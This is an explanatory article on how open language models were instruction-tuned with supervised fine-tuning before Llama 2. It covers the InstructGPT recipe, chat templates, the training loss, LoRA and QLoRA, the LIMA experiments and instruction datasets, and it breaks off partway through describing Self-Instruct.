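# Supervised fine-tuning of open models before Llama 2, and what leaderboards showed about it

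## Open language models and how they were tuned in early 2023

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. At the start of 2023 the best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, were proprietary, so anyone could send them questions but only their owners could inspect or retrain them. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers a family of models called LLaMA, and over the next five months university groups, start-ups and volunteers turned LLaMA and rival models into chat assistants. Nearly all of them used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains an existing model further on example prompts and answers. Public leaderboards soon ranked the results, and developers used high ranks to promote their models. The period ended in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, a second family whose chat versions went through a longer training process. How well a high rank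 reflected a model's quality or safety depends on how developers trained these models and how the leaderboards calculated their scores.

### Why a language model does not answer by default

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes as "pieces of words". LLaMA's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, a method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several, but numbers are split into single digits, so "2023" takes four tokens (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023).

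Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Training at this stage adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, also called its weights) so that the token that actually came next in existing text gets a higher probability. The text doesn't need to be labeled, so a great deal of it can be used. Touvron and colleagues trained the two smaller LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), on a trillion tokens each, and the 33B and 65B models on 1.4 trillion each. About four fifths of that text came from web crawls, and most of the rest from code, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers.

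Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Often that amounts to answering a question, but not reliably. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments and no story. When they asked it what a certain list did in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Both outputs are good predictions, because writing assignments on the web often appear in lists of writing assignments, and questions about code often appear in exams.

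Users could work around this by placing a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting), which makes an answer the most likely continuation. Fine-tuning removes the need for these examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes fine-tuning as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. On that view, most of an assistant's knowledge comes from its base model, and fine-tuning mainly changes how the model responds.

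### The InstructGPT recipe

In 2023, developers of open models could draw on the method OpenAI had published a year earlier for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning came first. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts that they or OpenAI's customers had written. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. The training task is still next-token prediction, but on text in which an answer always follows a request. A model trained this way is called an instruct model.

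Next, the contractors produced preference data, which record which answer to a prompt is better. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's own outputs, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Unlike a written example, which shows only one good answer, a ranking also marks plausible answers as worse. The rankings are noisy, though, as two contractors agreed on which output was better about 73% of the time.

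From the comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The training makes the difference between two answers' numbers match the odds that a person prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point above answer B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred; a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters. Reward models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose rankings were used in training, and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose rankings were not.

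Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then put the reward model to work. The instruct model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the instruct model so that high-scoring answers became more probable. What PPO maximised was not the bare score, however, but

r − β · log(p_new / p_SFT)

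where p_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, p_SFT is the probability under the model from the first stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term charges the model for drifting away from its starting point. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and without such a charge the training can settle on answers that score well and that people dislike.

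The contractors liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then the model with SFT alone, and they liked the model with both SFT and reinforcement learning best. At 175 billion parameters, they chose this last model over SFT alone about 73% of the time. OpenAI had hired these contractors, and the prompts came from its customers, but a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data ranked the models in much the same way. SFT took far less computation than reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues put it at 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), against 60 for reinforcement learning and 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

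Most open models of early 2023 stopped after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared a dozen public fine-tuning datasets in *How Far Can Camels Go?* but left out reinforcement learning because open resources for it were "still rare".

### What "alignment" meant to the builders

Developers called all of this tuning "alignment". In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) list both SFT and RLHF as "alignment techniques" and name usability first among their benefits. They asked volunteers for answers that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and safety-aware. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar standard from earlier work, by which a model is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

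In AI safety, "alignment" also includes the question of whether a system will keep doing what people intend when it is more capable than they are and they can no longer check its work. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, though they considered RLHF a building block for several proposals that do. They also said they had trained the model on the preferences of their contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than on any broader notion of human values.

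Even in the narrow sense of alignment, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and they wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that in most cases they followed the user's instructions even when this could cause harm. So when a developer in 2023 described a model as aligned, the safest reading is that it did what users asked. Whether it also declined dangerous requests depended on the training examples.

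### Open in what sense?

The word "open" was used loosely. Releasing a model's weights lets others run it and fine-tune it. Releasing the training data lets them see what the model was trained on and, with enough money, repeat the training. The licence determines what they may do with the weights and data, most importantly whether a company may build a product on the model. The early releases had almost every combination of available weights, available data and licence terms.

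| 2023 | Release | Developer | What it was | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | LLaMA | Meta | Base models, 7B to 65B | No |
| March | Alpaca | Stanford University | LLaMA 7B with SFT | No |
| March | Vicuna | LMSYS, a university collaboration | LLaMA 13B with SFT | No |
| April | Dolly 2.0 | Databricks, a data company | Pythia 12B with SFT | Yes |
| April | OpenAssistant | Volunteers, with the non-profit LAION | Conversation dataset, and models tuned on it | Yes, for the dataset |
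| May | MPT-7B | MosaicML, a start-up | Base model and three tuned versions | Yes, for the base and Instruct versions |
| May | Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Base and instruct models, 7B and 40B | Yes, for the base models, after a change of licence |
| June | MPT-30B | MosaicML | Larger base model and tuned versions | Yes, for the base model |
| July | Llama 2 | Meta | Base models, and chat models with SFT and RLHF | Yes, with conditions |

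Meta built LLaMA from publicly available text, but it granted access to the weights case by case and under a noncommercial licence. Everything made from LLaMA inherited that restriction. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) announced their model, *Alpaca*, on 13 March. They also barred commercial use because they had generated their 52,000 training examples with an OpenAI model whose terms forbid using it to develop competitors, and because they had not designed adequate safety measures. They published the examples and the training recipe at once but held back the weights while they sought guidance from Meta. Vicuna came out on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team released the weights but had no plan to release the data, some 70,000 conversations that users had had with ChatGPT and shared online.

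These projects were possible because they were cheap. Taori and colleagues spent less than $600, mostly on generating the examples, and LMSYS estimated that training its 13B model cost about $300. Base models cost far more, so the legal problem took longer to solve than the technical one.

Databricks avoided the limits on commercial use with Dolly 2.0. It started from Pythia, a base model from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and had its own employees write 15,000 prompts and answers, which it published under a Creative Commons licence (Willison, *Free Dolly*, 2023). In VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*, Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, complained that many supposedly open models were under "industrial capture", because the terms on their training data purported to limit commercial use. Ghodsi had a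 product to promote, but Alpaca's release notes support his complaint. OpenAssistant followed within days, with conversations that more than 13,500 volunteers had written and rated.

Pythia was a weaker starting point than LLaMA, and companies still lacked a base model of LLaMA's quality that they could use. MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, offered one, MPT-7B, on 5 May. According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, the base model cost about $200,000 and each tuned version cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Falcon came later the same month. Its first licence required commercial users to pay royalties, but the institute soon replaced it with Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, as Wolfe recounts in *Falcon*. The institute published only about 600 billion of the 5 trillion tokens of web text it had collected for training.

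A permissive licence on a model did not guarantee that its training data was open. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) surveyed 15 open projects in June 2023 and found that at best half of them shared their instruction-tuning data. They also noted that Falcon's developers advertised the family as ready for commercial use but had trained on Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT generated with itself and that Baize's creators had released for research only. According to Wolfe, the Baize data was used to train the instruct version of Falcon-40B, so the objection applies much more to the tuned model than to the base model.

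### Two kinds of ranking

New models arrived every few weeks, and developers and users compared them in two ways. In a fixed test, a model answers a set of questions with known answers, often multiple-choice, and a program computes the share it gets right. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, ranked models this way, and Falcon-40B-Instruct was first when Wolfe wrote. In a preference comparison, a person or another language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Five of Alpaca's developers blindly compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. LMSYS used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as the judge and reported that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote. In May, LMSYS opened Chatbot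 Arena, where the public votes between two models.

Unlike preference comparisons, fixed tests can rank base models, because a program can check which of the offered answers the model gives the highest probability without asking it to write anything. Falcon-40B's base version could therefore place above LLaMA-65B on the leaderboard, though neither had any training as an assistant. Wang and colleagues left the untuned LLaMA models out of their preference comparison because these could barely follow instructions without special prompting. Among the tuned models, they found that preference judgements by people or by GPT-4 failed to reflect differences in ability that the fixed tests exposed.

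## How supervised fine-tuning makes an instruct model

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a set of example conversations. The developer converts each one into a single string and trains the base model to predict the answers in it. The developer's choices in this process affect how the model behaves, and some also affect its leaderboard scores.

### Turning a conversation into text

A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role, usually "user" or "assistant". Sometimes a "system" message at the start holds general instructions. A language model takes only a sequence of tokens, so the developer needs a rule, called the chat template, for joining the messages and marking who wrote each one. Wang and colleagues put one marker before every user message, another before every assistant message, and an end-of-text marker after every answer.

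The model learns to write the end marker like any other token, and when the finished model produces it, the software stops generating and waits for the user. Without it, the model might go on to write the user's next question. For their model *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues added a new end-of-turn token because the base model might already have learned another meaning for the existing end-of-text token.

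Developers in 2023 had no common chat template. Some wrote plain labels such as "User" and "Bot" before each message, some used tags in brackets, and some used OpenAI's ChatML format, which puts special tokens at both ends of a message and writes the role in ordinary text. If a user picked the wrong template, the model still answered, but much worse and without warning. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) calls this a "silent error". In October 2023 Hugging Face added a way to store a model's template with its tokenizer.

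Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) compared seven instruct models' scores on IFEval with and without their chat templates. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing between 450 and 500 words. All seven models scored higher with their own template, and Zephyr-7B-beta gained the most, 39 percentage points. IFEval measures the skill that chat training teaches, so the effect on other tests may well be smaller. Still, a test that leaves out the template gives an instruct model a prompt format it wasn't trained on, and the Open LLM Leaderboard did not adopt templates until 2024.

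### The loss

The training program now runs the string through the model and measures how improbable the model finds the answer. This number is the loss. Wang and colleagues define it as

L = − Σⱼ log p_θ(tⱼ | t_<ⱼ) × (1 if tⱼ ∈ Y, otherwise 0)

Here tⱼ is the j-th token of the string, t_<ⱼ is all the tokens before it, and θ is the model's weights. p_θ(tⱼ | t_<ⱼ) is the probability the model assigns to tⱼ given those earlier tokens. Y is the set of tokens in the assistant's answers. The sum runs over the whole string, but the last factor is zero for tokens outside Y, so only the answer tokens contribute.

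Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to a loss of 2.30. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the loss equals −ln(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) = −ln 0.1, where 0.1 is the probability of the entire answer. If training raises the second token's probability to 0.5, the answer's probability doubles and the loss falls to 1.61. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch.

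During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own predictions, so the program can score all positions in one pass. In use, the model continues from the text it has already generated, including any mistakes.

If the prompt contributes nothing to the loss, the model reads the question but gets no training in writing questions. The measured benefit of this is small. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on four datasets, with and without the prompt in the loss, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average score was 38.6% when the loss covered only the answers and 37.5% when it covered everything. They did not test the effect on chat quality, and they trained their own best chat models, called Guanaco, on whole conversations, including the users' messages.

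The same method works for longer conversations. The developer puts the whole conversation in one string, and the model learns to predict each answer from everything before it, so a conversation with four answers supplies four training examples. LMSYS adapted Alpaca's training code in this way for Vicuna. It also raised the maximum length from 512 tokens to 2,048 and split conversations that exceeded the new limit, so some segments start in the middle of a discussion.

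Adding a few multi-turn conversations to the training data can make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues first trained LIMA on 1,000 examples, each a single question and answer. In ten live conversations, it failed at 15 of 42 turns. After they retrained it from the base model with 30 dialogues added, it failed at 1 of 46 turns.

### How long to train

How far the model moves from its starting point depends on the number of epochs, or passes through the data, and the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. Wang and colleagues used two epochs and a learning rate of 0.00002, halved for the two largest LLaMA models. The rate rose during the first 3% of the steps and then fell steadily. LIMA's dataset was small, so Zhou and colleagues repeated it more, running 15 epochs in batches of 32 examples, which comes to only about 470 updates of the weights.

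Developers normally stop training when the loss on examples held out of training starts to rise, a sign that the model is memorising its training data instead of learning to generalise. This rule didn't work for LIMA. Zhou and colleagues tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token (about 2.15 for the three-token answer above). Perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, got worse as training went on, even as ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher grades. The researchers instead used 50 development prompts to choose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

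So developers could not tell which model was the better assistant by comparing losses, even among versions of one model. They needed an outside measure of quality, which helps explain why public rankings appealed to them.

### Fine-tuning on one GPU

The early projects updated every weight in the model, which required powerful hardware. Taori and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B in three hours on eight A100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. LMSYS used eight A100s for a day. Training its 13B model would have cost about $1,000 at full price, but LMSYS rented spare capacity at a discount.

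At 65B parameters, memory becomes the obstacle. Dettmers and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model of this size needs more than 780 GB, while eight 80 GB cards have only 640 GB. That is 12 bytes per parameter, enough for a 16-bit weight, a 16-bit gradient (the direction in which to change the weight) and two 32-bit running averages that the training algorithm keeps.

Low-rank adaptation, from the paper *LoRA* (2021), avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Where a layer of the network would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

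W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, which is much smaller than d or k, and α, which sets the strength of the correction. When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 64, W₀ has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 524,288, about 3% as many. Only A and B need gradients and running averages. On GPT-3, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters but only a threefold saving in GPU memory, because the frozen weights still take up memory.

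QLoRA also shrinks the frozen weights by storing each one in 4 bits. The program splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every weight lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to one of 16 fixed values, which lie closer together near zero because most weights are small. The program also stores each block's largest absolute value, and compressing these numbers saves about 3 GB on a 65B model. For each calculation, it converts the weights it needs back to 16 bits. If GPU memory briefly runs short, it moves some of the optimizer's data to the computer's ordinary memory.

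With all of this, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B in less than 48 GB.

| Run (2023) | Method | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Full fine-tuning | 8 A100s | 3 hours |
| Vicuna 13B | Full fine-tuning | 8 A100s | 1 day |
| Guanaco 33B | QLoRA | 1 consumer GPU, 24 GB | Under 12 hours |
| Falcon-40B-Chat-v0.1 | QLoRA | 1 A100, 37 GB | About 10 hours |
| Guanaco 65B | QLoRA | 1 professional GPU, 48 GB | 24 hours |

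The saving seems to come with little loss of accuracy. Across four LLaMA sizes and two datasets, QLoRA models averaged 53.1% on MMLU, against 53.0% for LoRA with 16-bit weights. Dettmers and colleagues also matched full fine-tuning, but they tested this only on smaller models, because full fine-tuning at 11B and above needs more than one server. To match it, they had to put adapters on every linear layer. LoRA fell short when they followed the usual practice of adapting only some attention layers.

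Others adopted QLoRA the same month its paper came out. The model card for *Falcon-40B-Chat-v0.1* (2023) is dated 30 May, and the release contains only the adapters, which users attach to their own copy of Falcon-40B. QLoRA is still in use, for example in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), which applies it to a biology task. Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for the QLoRA paper. Training was cheap enough that a developer could try many datasets and publish whichever version scored best.

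### LIMA and the claim that tuning teaches style

LIMA tested how few examples a fine-tuning run needs. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, with no preference data and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit forum and 50 items from an existing research dataset, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. They wanted varied prompts and uniform answers. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only highly rated answers of between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and dropped any written in the first person. The full set has about 750,000 tokens, less than a millionth of LLaMA 65B's pretraining data.

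Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. LIMA's answer won or tied 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Because these figures include ties, they slightly overstate how often LIMA's answer was better. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA 65B that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In a separate check of 50 answers, Zhou and colleagues rated half as excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

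From this they argued for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. A further experiment supported this. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on Stack Exchange sets of increasing size, and ChatGPT's grades for the answers stayed level through a 16-fold increase in data, but filtering the data for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

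The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative because both models share a base and differ only in their fine-tuning. It shows that readers can prefer a model tuned on 1,000 careful examples to one tuned on 52,000 machine-written ones. The comparisons with commercial products are less informative because those models also had different pretraining. The test prompts also suited the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of them and took the other 70 from a Reddit forum, so most call for advice, explanations or stories, where presentation matters a lot.

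Other work supports the part of the claim about pretraining. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several base models of about 7B parameters on the same dataset mix and averaged each model's results over six tests. Pythia scored 26.2, LLaMA 38.3 and Llama 2 45.7, so the choice of base model made a difference of almost 20 points.

### Later tests of the claim

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the other part of the hypothesis, that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o compare the two copies' answers to these problems, using Zhou and colleagues' judging instructions. GPT-4o chose the LIMA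 copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

That result casts doubt on LIMA's evidence, because it shows that a preference comparison can favour the model that is wrong far more often. But when the second copy was tuned on questions that require several steps of fact-finding, GPT-4o preferred it, and it was also more accurate.

They also varied the amount of data. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. They then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as LIMA would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500.

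A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the mathematics copy trained on the test task, so its lead might come from learning to use an ability the base model already had. Raghavendra and colleagues partly concede this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Accuracy scores alone are not enough to distinguish better reasoning from better use of existing reasoning.

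*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of alignment that amounts to shallow changes in how the model picks its tokens, and adds only that part to the base model. This was enough to make the model safe and non-toxic on the paper's tests. On GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model improved but stayed behind the fully aligned one. By this measure, the hypothesis is right about some behaviours but incomplete for tasks that depend on knowledge or reasoning.

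Part of the trouble is that "superficial" had no definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed one based on the length of computer programs. Take a task T and a target score δ. The complexity of the task, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that can use the model and reach the target:

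C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

P is a program, len(P) is its length in bits, and P_θ is the same program with access to the model. The program may contain training examples, adapter weights or just a prompt, so its length can be used to compare very different ways of adapting a model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks would need a very long program without the model but need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the experiments give upper bounds on it.

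Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, with 3B to 32B parameters, on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance from a model. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After the developers' full post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level.

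This reconciles much of the earlier evidence. Pretraining makes the ability accessible, as Zhou and colleagues argued, but drawing out all of it can take far more than 1,000 examples. How much counts as superficial is a matter of choice, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold. So for the models of 2023, a small, well-chosen dataset could produce a convincing assistant without bringing out what its base model could do in mathematics.

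### What the loss leaves out

The loss rewards only a higher probability for each token in an example answer, and has no term that marks an answer as bad. When the right token's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the combined probability of all the other tokens falls by 0.15. The loss is the same whichever of them become less likely, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a dangerous falsehood. So when Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the one they preferred, they kept the preferred answer from each pair and discarded the other.

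The evidence that this mattered in practice is mixed. The InstructGPT experiments are good evidence that it did, since the contractors preferred the model with reinforcement learning to the one with SFT alone. Among open models, though, one comparison showed no visible advantage for RLHF. Guanaco 33B and an OpenAssistant model both came from LLaMA 33B and the same volunteer conversations, but Guanaco had only SFT and the OpenAssistant model had RLHF. When Dettmers and colleagues had GPT-4 grade both on 80 prompts, Guanaco got 97.8% of ChatGPT's score and the OpenAssistant model got 94.9%, with overlapping margins of error of more than four points each way. The two models also came from different teams, so this comparison can't settle the question.

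The loss also gives each answer token the same weight. A wrong digit that ruins a page of arithmetic counts no more than a "so" or a comma. Long answers outweigh short ones for the same reason. The wikiHow articles are a fifth of LIMA's examples but supply about half of its answer tokens, based on the average lengths that Zhou and colleagues give. Equal weighting would help explain why the loss was such a poor guide to LIMA's quality, and perhaps why formatting, which repeats from one example to the next, is learned so much sooner than reasoning. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

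A third problem is that fine-tuning may teach a model to make up facts. If an example answer contains a fact that the base model never learned, the loss still pushes the model to write it. The model may then learn a general habit of giving specific, confident answers whether or not it has the information. Guanaco did this when Dettmers and colleagues asked for the birth year of the singer who popularised "I'll Keep the Lovelight Burning". It named the wrong singer, Al Jolson, and gave Jolson's birth year. However, they were looking for failures, and one answer does not show that fine-tuning was the cause, since base models make things up too. Guanaco also correctly replied that it could not know the current time.

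SFT does not always make models less truthful. Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA 13B gave truthful and informative answers to 23.6% of TruthfulQA's questions. Fine-tuning on eleven of their twelve datasets raised that figure, and shared ChatGPT conversations raised it to 60%. But TruthfulQA is about popular myths, and a model can learn to reject those while still inventing details about obscure singers. SFT can also teach facts, though it uses the same loss whether an example teaches the model a fact or teaches it to state things it doesn't know. Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about news events from after its pretraining, and it used them better if it had first been trained to answer questions in several steps.

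The SFT loss has no term that keeps the model close to the one it started from. InstructGPT's RLHF objective included a penalty for drifting away, while SFT relies on a low learning rate and a short run to limit drift. Wang and colleagues found that most of their datasets lowered LLaMA 13B's scores on school mathematics and on TyDiQA, a test of question answering in 11 languages. The base model scored 43.2 on TyDiQA. It scored 30.5 after training on shared ChatGPT conversations and 23.5 after training on GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's prompts. They suspected forgetting, because these datasets contain little or no multilingual text.

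Longer answers may also account for part of the drop. TyDiQA scores answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which is usually short, and the answers in those two datasets average 358 and 162 tokens. A model that has learned to write at length would lose points even if it knew its languages as well as before. Length cannot explain the lower scores on MMLU, where the model only chooses an option. Seven of the eight datasets that Dettmers and colleagues tried left LLaMA 65B 0.9 to 6.7 points below its untuned MMLU score of 63.4%, even though QLoRA had not changed any of its original weights.

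## Where the instruction data came from

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write whatever its example answers contain, so it matters a lot who or what wrote them. OpenAI had paid contractors to write answers for InstructGPT. Developers of open models in 2023 mostly relied on cheaper sources: existing academic datasets, volunteers, the output of OpenAI's own models, and chats that people had posted online. The table lists the twelve public datasets that Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared, with average lengths in tokens and the licences they reported.

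| Dataset | Source of the answers | Examples | Prompt length | Answer length | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Academic datasets | 96,913 | 291 | 39 | Apache 2.0 |
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 100,000 (sample) | 356 | 31 | Apache 2.0 for the mixture |
| CoT | Academic datasets, with reasoning written out | 100,000 (sample) | 266 | 53 | Apache 2.0 for the mixture |
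| Dolly | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 118 | 91 | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 34,795 | 35 | 213 | Apache 2.0 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 42 | 29 | Apache 2.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 68,478 | 108 | 24 | MIT |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 28 | 65 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 20,022 | 36 | 68 | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 28 | 162 | Apache 2.0 |
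| Baize | ChatGPT | 210,311 | 18 | 53 | GPL 3.0 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other chatbots | 168,864 | 71 | 358 | Apache 2.0 |

### Academic tasks rewritten as instructions

Researchers made some instruction data from older datasets built for narrow tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Someone writes a template by hand, and a program fills it in with examples from the dataset. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, give the example of a template that combines two sentences with the question of whether the second is true given the first. The dataset's existing label, yes or no, becomes the answer. A single template can convert a whole dataset, so these collections grew large. Flan V2, from Google, has more than 15 million examples covering 1,836 tasks. Super-NaturalInstructions covers more than 1,600 tasks, which its creators took from existing benchmarks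 or had experts write, according to *MUFFIN* (2023).

Flan V2 includes most of the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. It also includes the CoT ("chain of thought") data, in which each answer contains the reasoning followed by the result. Wang, Ivison and colleagues separated CoT from Flan V2 and took 100,000 examples from each to make their sizes comparable with the other datasets.

These examples don't look much like a chat. The prompts are long, often because they contain a passage to read, and the answers are a few words or a sentence. They are also repetitive, since prompts built from the same template resemble one another. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) paired each prompt in a dataset with the most similar other prompt and used a score called BLEU to measure how many word sequences the two shared. The average was 61% for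 Super-NaturalInstructions and 8% for a set of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The table simplifies the Flan mixture's licensing. Google released the mixture under Apache 2.0, but Wang, Ivison and colleagues warn that the datasets inside it may have other terms. A company that wanted to be sure it was complying would have had to check each dataset's terms.

### Answers written by people

Databricks got its 15,000 examples by running a contest among its 5,000 employees. Participants answered opinion questions (such as why people like comedy films), extracted and summarised information from Wikipedia, and wrote love letters, poems and songs (SiliconANGLE, *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use*, 2023). The categories came from the InstructGPT paper, and TensorFlow's catalogue entry lists seven, including brainstorming, classification and two kinds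 of question answering. Some examples add a supporting text to the instruction, which probably explains why Dolly's prompts are over three times as long as OpenAssistant's.

Dolly's licence allows commercial use, but anyone who publishes an adapted version must do so under the same terms. The dataset's main fault is that it is small. Everyone who wrote it worked for one software company, which may also have narrowed the range of subjects and styles.

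OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts of its conversations. The data is in 35 languages, according to *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024). Its prompts average 35 tokens and its answers 213. Of the five datasets that did not come from a language model, it is the only one with answers that long and the only one in which conversations continue past the first answer. This made it the closest data to ChatGPT's output that developers could use without involving OpenAI.

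The contributors to both datasets knew that their writing would train language models, unlike some people whose words ended up in other training sets in 2023.

### Self-Instruct

Writing examples by hand is slow, and people asked to invent tasks tend to think of the same popular ones. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) generated most of their examples with the base model GPT-3, repeating the following steps.

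1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. These start off the task pool.
2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 generated in earlier rounds, and puts them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
3. GPT-3 sorts the new instructions. A prompt with 31 solved examples gets it to mark which ones are classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small set of possible answers.
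4. GPT-3 writes examples for each instruction. For most tasks it writes an input (such as a paragraph to summarise), if the task needs one, and then the answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to match.
5. The program filters the results and adds the surviving instructions to the pool.

The second step uses the tendency that made GPT-3 answer a request for a frog story with more story assignments, because here the researchers want more assignments.

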